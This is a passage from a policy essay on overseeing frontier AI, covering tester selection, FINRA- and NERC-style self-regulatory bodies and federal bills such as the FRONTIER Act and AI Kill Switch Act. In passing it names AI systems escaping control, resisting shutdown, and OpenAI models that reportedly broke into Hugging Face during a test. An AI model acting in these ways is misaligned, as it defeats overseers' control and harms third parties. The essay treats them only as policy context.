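Some auditors will have to follow their own profession's rules. An American accounting firm must be independent of its client when it carries out a formal examination, while a consultancy can call almost anything an audit. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, has begun offering an AI audit with the company AIUC. The audit combines SOC 2, a common examination of a company's security controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. It seems better suited to businesses selling AI agents than to a developer deciding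 whether a new model is too dangerous to release.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward. Companies have until January 31, 2027, to put minimum internal standards in place, so an auditor hired in December may have no finished standards to audit against. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The administration's AI task force had 120 days from early October, or until around the start of February, to report on the government's role (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). Any qualifications it recommends for auditors would come after the companies have chosen theirs.

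### Who should choose the tester

Developers usually choose their own testers now. The Federation of American Scientists complains in its proposal *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) that safety claims rest entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. Government tests are an exception, but the public rarely sees the results. Letting the developer choose is fast, and access is easy to arrange because the two sides already trust each other. But it also lets the developer pick an undemanding tester, or stop using one that finds too many problems.

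The government could require developers to choose from testers it has accredited. Accreditation would exclude the least competent testers and could make the conditions suggested by the summer's incidents compulsory. But developers could still choose the most lenient accredited tester. An administration could also withhold accreditation from a tester it disliked, so the criteria would have to be public and rejected testers would need a way to appeal.

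The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, suggests that several specialised private bodies could compete to develop tests, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. CAISI would set a minimum standard for all of them. Officials could compare their results and publish how well each performed, which would make lenient testers easier to spot. Competition might also produce better tests, though the institute admits that Congress would have to guard against testers competing by lowering their standards.

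A third party could instead assign the tester and pay it from a common fund. Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, provide good evidence for this approach. Esther Duflo and other economists found that these auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. In an experiment published in 2013, the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

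The Gujarat experiment changed several things at once, so random assignment of auditors may not explain all of the improvement. Measuring chimney smoke is also much more routine than testing an AI model, and Gujarat had many more auditors than there are competent AI testers. A randomly assigned AI tester might work for a competitor or know too little about the danger being tested.

Fairly few testers are needed, though. At the recent pace of six models in three months, developers would release 24 a year. If a team takes three weeks to test each model for a particular danger, testing all 24 would take 72 weeks of work, enough for about one and a half teams. With three teams, every model could be tested independently by two of them.

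Assigning testers from an accredited pool looks like the best arrangement for any test that could delay a release. NIST could accredit testers separately for hacking, biology and deception, and a clearinghouse outside both the industry and the White House could choose among them. Developers could object to a tester that also worked for a competitor, but would have to give a reason. They could still hire anyone they liked for additional tests. The government would have to run the classified tests itself, although outside testers with clearances could check some of its work.

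## A self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA

Someone would have to accredit the testers, write the rules they apply and act on what they find. Several people in the AI industry want to give these tasks to a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), a private body, funded by an industry, that makes binding rules for that industry under a government agency's supervision. They would base it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates stockbrokers in the United States.

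### How FINRA works

FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokerage firms, licenses the people who work in them, watches trading for manipulation and insider dealing, and resolves disputes. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. It has a little over 3,000 member firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for financial markets, supervises it.

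Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion usually ends a firm's brokerage business. An ordinary trade association can't threaten its members with a comparable penalty.

FINRA submits proposed rules to the SEC, which publishes them for comment. The SEC normally has 45 days to approve a rule, reject it or start proceedings that can extend the process to about 240 days. Thomas notes that the SEC can also "abrogate, add to, and delete from" the rules of any self-regulatory organization it supervises.

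FINRA's examiners inspect firms' records and visit risky firms more often. Most resulting disputes end in a settlement. If a firm won't settle, its case goes to a panel, usually made up of a professional hearing officer and two people from the industry. The firm can appeal to a national council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. It generally doesn't have to pay a fine or serve a suspension until its appeals within FINRA and at the SEC are over.

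### Four plans for an AI version

Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked for technology start-ups and the White House budget office, proposed a FINRA for AI in April 2026 and published a detailed design in July. In June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) adopted the idea under the name "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO. Hassabis made his own proposal on July 14 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*.

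Three days later Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of that article, relies on unnamed sources and leaves most of the plan's details open.

| | Thomas | Google | Hassabis | Bessent plan, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
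| Members | Companies with a model at 10²⁶ FLOP or more | Companies with a frontier model: 10²⁶ FLOP at first, a capability test later | Companies whose models reach set benchmark scores | Unknown |
| Board | Independent majority, with elected industry seats | Independent directors and industry representatives | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives | Unknown, but AI and Wall Street firms would help set standards |
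| Funding | Levy on companies that supply computing power | Industry | Mostly industry | Unknown |
| Supervisor | New agency in the Commerce Department, built from CAISI | Commerce, Treasury, Energy or another agency | Federal government, no agency named | SEC, or later perhaps a Treasury official |
| Testing | Safety tests before any use, even internal | Yearly audits of procedures, and later of the models | Up to 30 days of tests before release | Unknown |
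| Enforcement | The body's own staff, with appeals | Audits, and a signed statement before each major release | A model that fails can't be deployed in the US, once the tests are compulsory | Unknown |
| Starting point | Voluntary agreement, followed by a law | Voluntary audits | Voluntary, then compulsory | Unknown |

Google's version would require the least of developers at first. Each company would publish its own safety framework and hire an auditor once a year to check that it had followed the framework. The auditor would work from a predefined set of documents, and the company could correct problems before the report became final. The report would go to FARO confidentially, so the public might never learn of a bad report. Independent auditors would assess the models themselves only after FARO had adopted technical standards.

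It isn't clear how much of this would be compulsory. Google's paper describes FINRA and similar bodies as writing binding rules for their members, but its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, called the audits "voluntary" when he introduced the paper (Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*). Both could be right if the audits started as voluntary and FARO got its binding powers later. Some of Google's precedents aren't compulsory either. For example, doctors don't have to join the American Medical Association, and it doesn't license them.

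The standards body Hassabis proposes would test models from the start. It would write the first tests in consultation with developers, update them perhaps every three months, and eventually build secret tests of its own. Once the assessment was "shown to be effective and robust", models would have to pass it. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide that the tests were good enough, or how a developer could challenge a failing result.

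He would also let the body coordinate a slowdown in development if the risks became serious enough, a power that neither Thomas nor Google proposes. Competitors that agree to slow down would ordinarily risk an antitrust case. Thomas wants Congress to create an antitrust exception for cooperation on safety.

Hassabis hoped to have the new body running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). It did not exist in early December. Thomas expects Congress to be slow and suggests starting without it. The president could use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement among developers, which would protect them from antitrust liability. The developers would write testing guidelines for CAISI to approve, and federal agencies could then buy AI only from companies that followed them.

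### Competing private bodies

Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* instead proposes that the government license several private bodies, each with its own standards, and let developers choose which one to join. A certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers caused by misusing its models. Joining would be voluntary, with the legal protection as the incentive.

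With several bodies, no single group of companies could control the rules for everyone. A body with clumsy tests would lose members to a better one, but it could also lose them to a more lenient one. Ball responds that the government could revoke a careless body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose the protection. That gives developers a reason to avoid an obviously lax certifier, but officials might hesitate to revoke a licence because doing so could expose several of the country's largest AI companies to lawsuits at once.

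The liability shield that Ball offers as an incentive has also become harder to win support for. In September 2026 Bessent said the government would not be a liability shield for AI companies, an arrangement he called "good business for them, bad business for the American people" (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). FINRA's members get no such shield and belong because the law requires them to.

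### Where the Bessent plan stands

In July the plan was with Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and one source told Bloomberg that President Trump had not yet seen it. It was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about hacking and AI companies that wanted more predictable treatment after the disputes over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Officials had sped up their work on AI policy after the release of China's Kimi K3 caused AI-related shares to fall.

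The administration then drafted an executive order to create an SRO for companies with state-of-the-art models and circulated it internally, two people who had seen the draft told The Information. But the effort lost momentum, according to the headline of The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. Hess (2026) also described the order as stalled on August 28 in *US still pinning down AI approach*.

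By September it was unclear who would supervise the body. Bloomberg's sources had named the SEC, but the Berkeley law professor Gadinis (2026) wrote in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that the Treasury's version would report to a Treasury official. Gadinis was responding to a post in which President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

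Two weeks later the president signed the voluntary accord with six companies. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

The idea may still return through the administration's AI task force. Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads it and Bessent is a member, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). Clayton chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may permit industry leaders to establish a self-regulatory organization for safety and security standards.

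So far the task force has worked on what happens inside each company. The December commitments that Stan lists include a timetable for technical safety controls and a meeting of an independent board committee, but no outside regulator. The administration seems to have neither adopted the Bessent plan nor publicly dropped it.

### A contested test result under Thomas's design

Thomas gives the most detail about what would happen when a developer disputes a result. Suppose his SRO required a model's safeguards to let through at most 1% of forbidden hacking requests. Its staff make 1,000 attempts on a new model, and 14 succeed. That rate, 1.4%, is over the limit, but a model whose true rate was exactly 1% would let through 14 or more in about 13% of such tests.

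The developer contests the finding, arguing that six of the 14 answers only repeated what any textbook contains, which would lower the rate to 0.8%. Under Thomas's design, the two sides would first try to settle, aiming to fix the problem rather than punish anyone. Staff might offer to make another 4,000 attempts while the developer releases the model to a few approved customers. If 30 of those attempts succeed, the total is 44 in 5,000, or 0.88%, and the model passes even by the staff's count.

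Now suppose 60 succeed. The total is 74, or about 1.5%, and the developer still insists that the staff are counting harmless answers. The case goes to formal adjudication, which Thomas would reserve for rare and intractable conflicts. If the developer loses, it can appeal to the SRO's board.

Some board members would come from the developer's competitors, which could gain a great deal from a month's delay in the model's release. The SRO would need to keep those members out of decisions about the model. Even if they took part, they couldn't decide the case alone, because independent members would outnumber them.

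After the board, the developer could appeal to the supervisor, the agency that Thomas would build from CAISI, and finally to a federal court. Judges would probably defer to the experts on what counts as a harmful answer and ask whether the SRO had followed its own rules and given adequate reasons.

These stages resemble FINRA's, but a broker who appeals against a suspension can usually keep working in the meantime, whereas under Thomas's rules a model has to pass before anyone uses it. If the hearing and the three appeals took 30 days each, the developer would wait 120 days. At the recent pace of six releases in three months, other companies would launch about eight models in that time, so most developers would settle even if they were right.

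Short deadlines for each stage would help. So would a standard rule that lets approved customers use a borderline model during an appeal, at least if its safeguards only narrowly failed. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the developer should probably have to wait for the outcome of the appeal.

### Pay, money and speed

Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. The ordinary federal pay scale tops out just under $200,000, so an agency hiring from the leading developers would offer most candidates an 80% pay cut. A private body could pay the market rate. Google makes the same argument and adds that FARO's staff could hold security clearances.

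Thomas would fund the body through a levy on companies that supply computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. If these companies took in $300 billion a year, a 0.1% levy would raise $300 million. That would pay for 100 engineers at $1 million each and leave $200 million for everything else, including computing power for tests. A start-up that rents $20 million of computing power would pay $20,000. Congress would set an upper and a lower limit on the levy, so the body's income wouldn't depend on yearly budget negotiations.

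The levy is also meant to stop any one developer from using its money as leverage. It would do this better than membership fees, because five members sharing the cost equally would each supply a fifth of the budget. But Google and Microsoft, which develop AI models, are also among the largest suppliers of computing power, so they would still collect a large share of the money.

Thomas admits that Congress could give a government agency the same freedom over pay and funding, but he thinks it never would. This is a little too strong, since some bank regulators already charge the banks they supervise and pay their staff more than the ordinary federal scale, though nothing close to $1 million.

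An industry body can draft rules quickly because its staff and members know the technology, but the supervisor must still approve them. If approval took the 240 days that the SEC can spend on a difficult FINRA rule, developers would release about 16 models in the meantime. Hassabis's quarterly updates would then be impossible unless the supervisor approved the procedure for updating tests once and let the SRO change the questions without further approval.

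A private body also has little reason to keep writing rules. Thomas thinks it would serve its own interests best by writing one set that satisfied the law and then stopping. He would therefore let the supervisor require the SRO to write a rule on a particular subject by a fixed date. If the SRO's response was inadequate, the supervisor could write the rule itself.

### Distance from the president

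Thomas relies on a private board for independence because of *Trump v. Slaughter*, the June 2026 Supreme Court decision that lets the president dismiss the heads of almost every federal agency. Board members would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them. A president angry with a company couldn't replace the people testing its model with more compliant ones.

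Gadinis is unconvinced, because every proposal of this kind still leaves final authority with a federal official whom the president can fire. Thomas's supervisor would approve the SRO's budget, could veto candidates for its board, and would hear appeals. A president could use any of these powers to help a friend or hurt an enemy.

The private board would still make such interference harder to carry out and easier to see. In June, officials held back GPT-5.6 by asking OpenAI privately. Under Thomas's design, the supervisor would have to overturn a decision the SRO had already made, and the developer could take the matter to court. The gain is modest and depends on courts accepting that a private body can hold such powers.

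### What the electricity grid's regulator adds

Thomas and Google also cite the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for keeping the power grid running. NERC is in some ways a better precedent than FINRA because it tries to prevent rare disasters that can spread from one company to millions of people, whereas FINRA mostly protects investors from dishonest or careless brokers.

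The electricity industry founded NERC in 1968, after a huge blackout in the north-east, and for almost 40 years its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Congress responded with a 2005 law that allowed binding standards, the first of which took effect in 2007. NERC can now impose fines of more than $1 million a day for a serious violation, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC).

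Hassabis hopes that binding rules for AI "could quickly follow" a voluntary period. NERC's history suggests that an industry's rules can stay voluntary for decades unless a disaster or a legal deadline forces the change.

NERC also shows how much an SRO's speed depends on its supervisor. After a cold spell shut down power plants across Texas in February 2011, staff at FERC and NERC recommended that plants prepare for freezing weather, and NERC issued voluntary guidance. A far worse storm in February 2021 left more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses without power, and over 200 people died. The first compulsory standard on cold weather took effect in April 2023, twelve years after the recommendation.

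NERC took years in that case but moved much faster after gunmen damaged a Californian substation in 2013. In March 2014 FERC gave it 90 days to propose a standard for physical security, and NERC met the deadline. The two problems weren't equally hard, and other factors may have affected the timing, but the comparison supports Thomas's plan to let the supervisor set deadlines.

If NERC proposes a poor standard, FERC can only send it back and can't write one itself. Thomas's proposal would give the supervisor the stronger power that the SEC has over FINRA.

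Thomas borrows another feature from NERC, where a committee of the industry's technical experts can warn the board directly about new risks. He wants a similar committee of safety officers from the AI companies. The SRO could also require officers who approve safety tests to hold a licence. An officer under pressure to approve a dangerous model would then have a professional reason to refuse, because they could lose their licence for a false approval. They would keep the licence if they moved to another company.

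### Whether the largest developers would control it

The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised Hassabis's plan. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, wrote that the idea was gaining momentum but asked whether it was good. Broad support from the companies makes a new body easier to create, but it may also mean that they expect the body to do what they want.

FINRA's large membership gives it some protection against this. Its board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and more than 3,000 firms share those ten industry seats, so no single firm has much influence. If an AI body had six members and the same ten industry seats, every member could have at least one.

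Thomas wants members to elect the industry's representatives so that no company is guaranteed a seat. He would allow each founding company its own seat at first and switch to elections once there were enough members. But if only a handful of companies can afford to build frontier models, there may never be enough members to make the switch.

Under Thomas's method, a candidate for independent governor would need majorities of both the sitting independent governors and the industry governors. Thomas sees this as a way to find people the industry respects, but any five of the ten industry governors could also block a well-qualified critic.

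His better answer is that developers are rivals. A company with excellent protection against biological misuse would gain from a strict biology test, because its competitors would have to spend more to pass. Members would therefore often want the SRO to enforce its rules on one another. They would lose that incentive when a rule burdens them all about equally, as a ban on using untested models inside the company might. Every member would then prefer a weak rule, so the supervisor would have to insist on a strong one.

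Member companies could capture the SRO's staff as well as its board. An engineer who hopes to work for OpenAI may go easy on it. Paying staff $1 million a year reduces the temptation to leave, and Thomas wants permanent staff who report to the SRO's board. But he would also let member companies lend employees to the committees that draft rules, and those employees would bring loyalty to their companies as well as current expertise.

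Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* raises a different objection, that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem. Under Google's plan, FARO would deal with national security and public safety, while most other harms would be left to existing laws, with some amendments. This narrow scope is reasonable for a review before release. The objection applies more to Google's wider programme, but an SRO's members could similarly limit what counts as a problem by leaving an awkward risk out of its tests.

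Gadinis would remove the industry's seats altogether. He points to the international accounting standards board, which the profession set up in 1973 and ran itself for about 25 years. The SEC refused to recognise its rules until the board changed. From 2001 its members worked full-time, gave up their ties to accounting firms, and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. More than 140 jurisdictions now require its standards. A board like this would be harder for developers to capture, though it would still need people who understand frontier models, and most of them work for the developers. It would also only set standards, so someone else would have to test the models and enforce the results.

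### FINRA's own record

FINRA and its predecessor missed large frauds. A committee of FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that its examiners had received several credible warnings between 2003 and 2005 about Allen Stanford's fraudulent certificates of deposit but failed to stop him. The fraud cost investors billions of dollars. FINRA's examiners also inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm for years without discovering his Ponzi scheme, and Madoff had once held senior positions in the industry's self-regulatory body.

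FINRA's routine discipline has also been uneven. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied a decade of FINRA's records and found that about 7% of financial advisers had a history of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found work in the industry within a year.

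Defenders of the model can reply that the government did no better. The SEC's inspector general found that the agency's Fort Worth office had suspected Stanford of running a Ponzi scheme since 1997, and that the agency had received detailed complaints about Madoff since 1992. The cases are therefore poor evidence that a government regulator would have done better, but stronger evidence against expecting two layers of oversight to catch what one misses, because the SRO and its supervisor both failed.

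An AI body's failures would also be harder to remedy than FINRA's. Investors who lose money to a dishonest broker can sometimes recover part of it, and FINRA can bar the broker afterwards. If reviewers wrongly clear an open-weight model that helps people make biological weapons, nobody can undo the release. The AI body would therefore need to catch a much larger share of serious problems than FINRA does, and catch them earlier.

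### Small and open developers

Small companies fear that they won't be able to afford to join an SRO. To address this, Hassabis proposes exempting models below the frontier, which would exempt most start-ups and universities. Any company whose model reached the benchmarks could become a "Frontier Lab", a title he expects to carry significant prestige. That prestige could attract new members, but it could also lead customers to avoid companies without the title. Some small developers already fear that the government's current review will have this effect.

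Hassabis would give open-source representatives seats on the board and says the rules could apply to open and closed models alike. Equal treatment would be harder on developers of open-weight models. They can't rely on safeguards to pass review, so an open model with a dangerous ability might never pass.

That outcome may be right for the most dangerous models. But closed developers would gain from it commercially, and under an SRO they would help set the pass mark for their competitors. Thomas would avoid this conflict of interest by leaving the rules for open-weight models to the supervisor. The companies that deploy these models would then have no vote and would have to make their case to a government agency.

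### Judging a model's danger

FINRA mostly checks conduct against rules that people already understand, such as whether a broker told a customer about a fee or a firm kept the required records. Examiners can answer these questions from documents, usually after the event. FINRA doesn't decide whether a share is too dangerous for the public to buy.

An AI body would have to predict what millions of people might do with a model none of them has used yet. Its evidence would be tests that might miss a hidden ability or exaggerate a harmless one. It could face questions closer to those a drug regulator asks before approving a medicine, but with weeks instead of years to answer them.

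Google's procedural audits fit FINRA's way of working much better. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, protected its model weights and reported its incidents. Nguyen and colleagues similarly propose certifying a developer's processes. Such checks could begin soon and would catch careless companies, but they would do less about a company that followed every procedure and still built a model too dangerous to release.

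In that case, someone has to decide how much risk the public should accept in return for a better model. Thomas's board, with industry holding nearly half the seats, would make the first decision on such questions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Dario Amodei would give a federal agency the power to block a release from the first day.

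## A new federal regulator: the case for and against

Others besides Amodei want a federal agency that can block a release. By December 2026, members of both parties had drafted bills to give the government that power, and none of the bills would let an industry body write the rules. The bills differ on who should do the testing and whether a developer should need permission for every launch.

### Where to put a regulator

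Congress could create a new independent agency, as it did for nuclear power. Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear energy and regulated its safety, and critics thought it favored promotion. Congress split the two jobs and gave safety to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Under most of the current bills, the Commerce Department would have a similar conflict, because it would regulate the same American companies it helps to sell technology abroad. A separate agency would avoid this conflict, but Congress would have to write its powers from scratch and fund it, and the Senate would have to confirm its leaders. It would also be less independent than the NRC was designed to be, because the president can now dismiss the heads of such agencies.

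Enlarging CAISI would be quicker, because it already has testers and agreements with five developers. But CAISI, which the Commerce Department created, has no law establishing it and can't compel a developer to do anything. A House Science Committee bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would put CAISI into law, Roll Call reported, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. To become a regulator, CAISI would also need the power to demand access to models, write binding rules and punish violations.

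Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, want the Energy Department to test frontier models. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the department for testing before selling them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The department already has the national laboratories, so Congress would mainly have to make participation compulsory and pay for the tests. But the department is also responsible for nuclear weapons and much else, so it might give AI too little attention.

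OpenAI and Anthropic both proposed federal frameworks in June, the same month the government restricted their models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) notes that OpenAI published its blueprint on June 2, the week Altman met congressional leaders. Anthropic would use companies' finances to decide which ones are covered, and Amodei would give a federal agency the final decision on blocking releases.

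### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July after reworking an earlier draft for seven weeks. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, had opposed the draft because it would have kept states from passing even light transparency rules. The group endorsed the bill after the sponsors narrowed that restriction, according to Capitol Releases.

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adds duties as developers get bigger:

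| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a risk report with each release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the past three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year; report every three months on the risks of internal use |
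| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI in the past three years | Hire a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Developers would not need permission to release a model. They would have to publish their risk assessments and the results no later than the release, so officials might first see them that day.

The verifiers would be private organisations licensed by the Commerce Department. They would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without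 real human oversight, or escaping control.

A verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. This condition is sensible, but it could rule out experienced firms such as Irregular, whose clients are developers. The duty to hire a verifier would begin a year after Commerce licensed the first one able to take the work. If Commerce took the full 180 days the bill allows for writing the licensing rules, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if no suitable firm applied.

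A more serious flaw is that Commerce could raise the compute threshold but not lower it, on the assumption that cheaper computing will bring in too many ordinary models. The bill doesn't cover a model trained with 10²⁶ operations or fewer, however capable it is, so a developer could launch the small distilled model in the earlier example without a risk report. As training methods improve, the bill would miss more capable models, and Commerce would have to ask Congress to lower the threshold.

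The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use in an emergency. The procedure has several steps:

- The Secretary issues a provisional order after deciding that a model appears to present an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too pressing.
- The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must share the evidence and show that it supports the order.
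- The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. The Secretary can replace it with a final order, which requires written reasons and lasts 90 days, and can renew that order on new findings.
- The developer can challenge a final order in court. Until there is one, courts can hear only constitutional claims.

In June, Anthropic would have been better off with this procedure than with a letter that contained no details, because it would have received the evidence and the conditions for lifting the order. But Fable 5 was unavailable for only 19 days. A provisional order would have covered that whole period, and no court could have examined the evidence while the order was in force, or afterward if the Secretary let it lapse.

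Anthropic's main defence, that weaker models could do the same things, might not have worked either. The bill exempts information that people can find elsewhere, but it doesn't count another general-purpose AI model as a source. Anthropic could still have argued that the help was already publicly available, which matters under another part of the definition.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a similar procedure, with a temporary power to restrict models, compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Conner would apply those checks whichever law the government used, including when it restricted open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act has no override, but Congress would be told of each order within three days. The act would bar every official, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a model because of imminent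 catastrophic risk. That might have stopped Commerce from using export controls on Fable 5, but a future administration could avoid the bar by citing another reason, such as the risk of foreign military use.

A developer that broke the reporting or verification rules would face fines of up to $1 million a day. Defying an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

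### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have proposed regulating models already in use. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would require no tests or reports before release. It would cover companies that offer others access to an AI system, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and built it with computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices.

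These companies would have to be able to cut off users and shut the system down, and would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a shutdown or a milder measure. Triggers for such an order include ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or a system that resists shutdown. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and should get an answer within five days, though no answer would count as a refusal. It could also go to a federal appeals court without waiting for a final order, which is better protection than the FRONTIER Act offers. Fines would reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for ignoring an order.

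Supporters quoted by Rep. Lieu's office argue that companies able to stop their AI agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets. That may be true of some business customers, but the bill would also let officials switch off a product those customers depend on. The bill therefore calls for the department to consider the effect on critical infrastructure, and possible measures include reverting the system to an earlier version.

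The Kill Switch Act may not cover the kind of accident that gave it momentum. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Trahan warned that the break-in could be the first of a series of escalating accidents, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). But the bill counts only incidents outside red-teaming and other structured testing, and the break-in began in a test. Officials could argue that an attack on a real company is no longer a test, and Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill.

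### Where the bills stand

Neither bill has become law. The U.S. House of Representatives recorded the introduction of the Kill Switch Act on July 23. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Trahan has since published a revised version. Two stronger proposals joined them in the week of December 4, when Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared all but the Kill Switch Act:

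| Bill | Regulator | Who tests | Approval before release | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce | Licensed verifiers | Not required, but the government can block a model | Trahan's revision, without Obernolte's formal support |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security | Nobody, before release | Not required | Introduced in the House |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce, through CAISI | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards, and the government can block them | Bipartisan discussion draft |
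| MONITOR Act | Commerce | Licensed verifiers | Required | New bill from Senator Schiff |

The revised FRONTIER Act still has no binding federal safety standards. It also no longer overrides stronger state laws, which may make Republican votes harder to win. A single national rule had been one of the July bill's attractions. In a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praised the bill for replacing "a fifty-state patchwork".

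Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, although the power to halt a model in an emergency would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the draft's biggest problem. At the recent pace, developers would release about 36 models during those 18 months.

Congress has been slow to act. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) saw more willingness to regulate but no quick route to a law, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described President Trump as still opposed. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on January 3 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

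Democrats will control the next Congress, but to enact a law they will need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects a veto threat to push lawmakers towards lighter rules.

### What a public agency offers

A government agency normally has to publish its proposed rules, answer comments and defend the result in court. Congress can also question its leaders and cut its budget more directly than it can with a private body. These checks are not automatic, since government agencies run the current review and its rules are secret. A new agency would be more open only if the law required it, which the July FRONTIER Act does only in part. The Act would make developers publish their verifiers' reports with sensitive parts removed, but would exempt the government's copies from freedom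 of information requests.

An agency can also have powers over people outside the industry. FINRA can demand records from its members but can't issue subpoenas to anyone else. Investigators of the Hugging Face break-in would want evidence from Hugging Face and perhaps from cloud companies, which might not belong to an AI industry body. The Kill Switch Act would let Homeland Security subpoena documents and testimony from any of them.

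Many supporters of an agency distrust industry funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare such funding to the system in which companies paid credit-rating agencies to rate their debt, which damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They think AI companies should contribute no money to writing safety standards but could pay for shared testing tools. They also doubt that allied governments would accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

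But a public agency may still take industry money. Drug companies' fees pay for much of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) work on medicines, and the NRC recovers nearly all its budget from the companies it regulates. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would pay their own verifiers. Commerce could limit the effects of this conflict of interest by revoking a verifier's licence or ordering extra assessments, but a verifier would still have a reason to please developers that might hire it again. The SAFE AI Act would avoid this conflict by using government evaluators.

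Civilian control matters because the agency that writes the rules also decides how much the public may know. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, and colleagues warn that national security restrictions tend to spread when nobody defines their limits. They propose that a small group with security clearances pass intelligence about threats to testers, without letting the government write the tests. They also want agreement in advance on which findings to publish, which to share only with the developer and which to classify. A civilian agency could work this way and still use the NSA's knowledge of hacking.

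### The objections to a regulator

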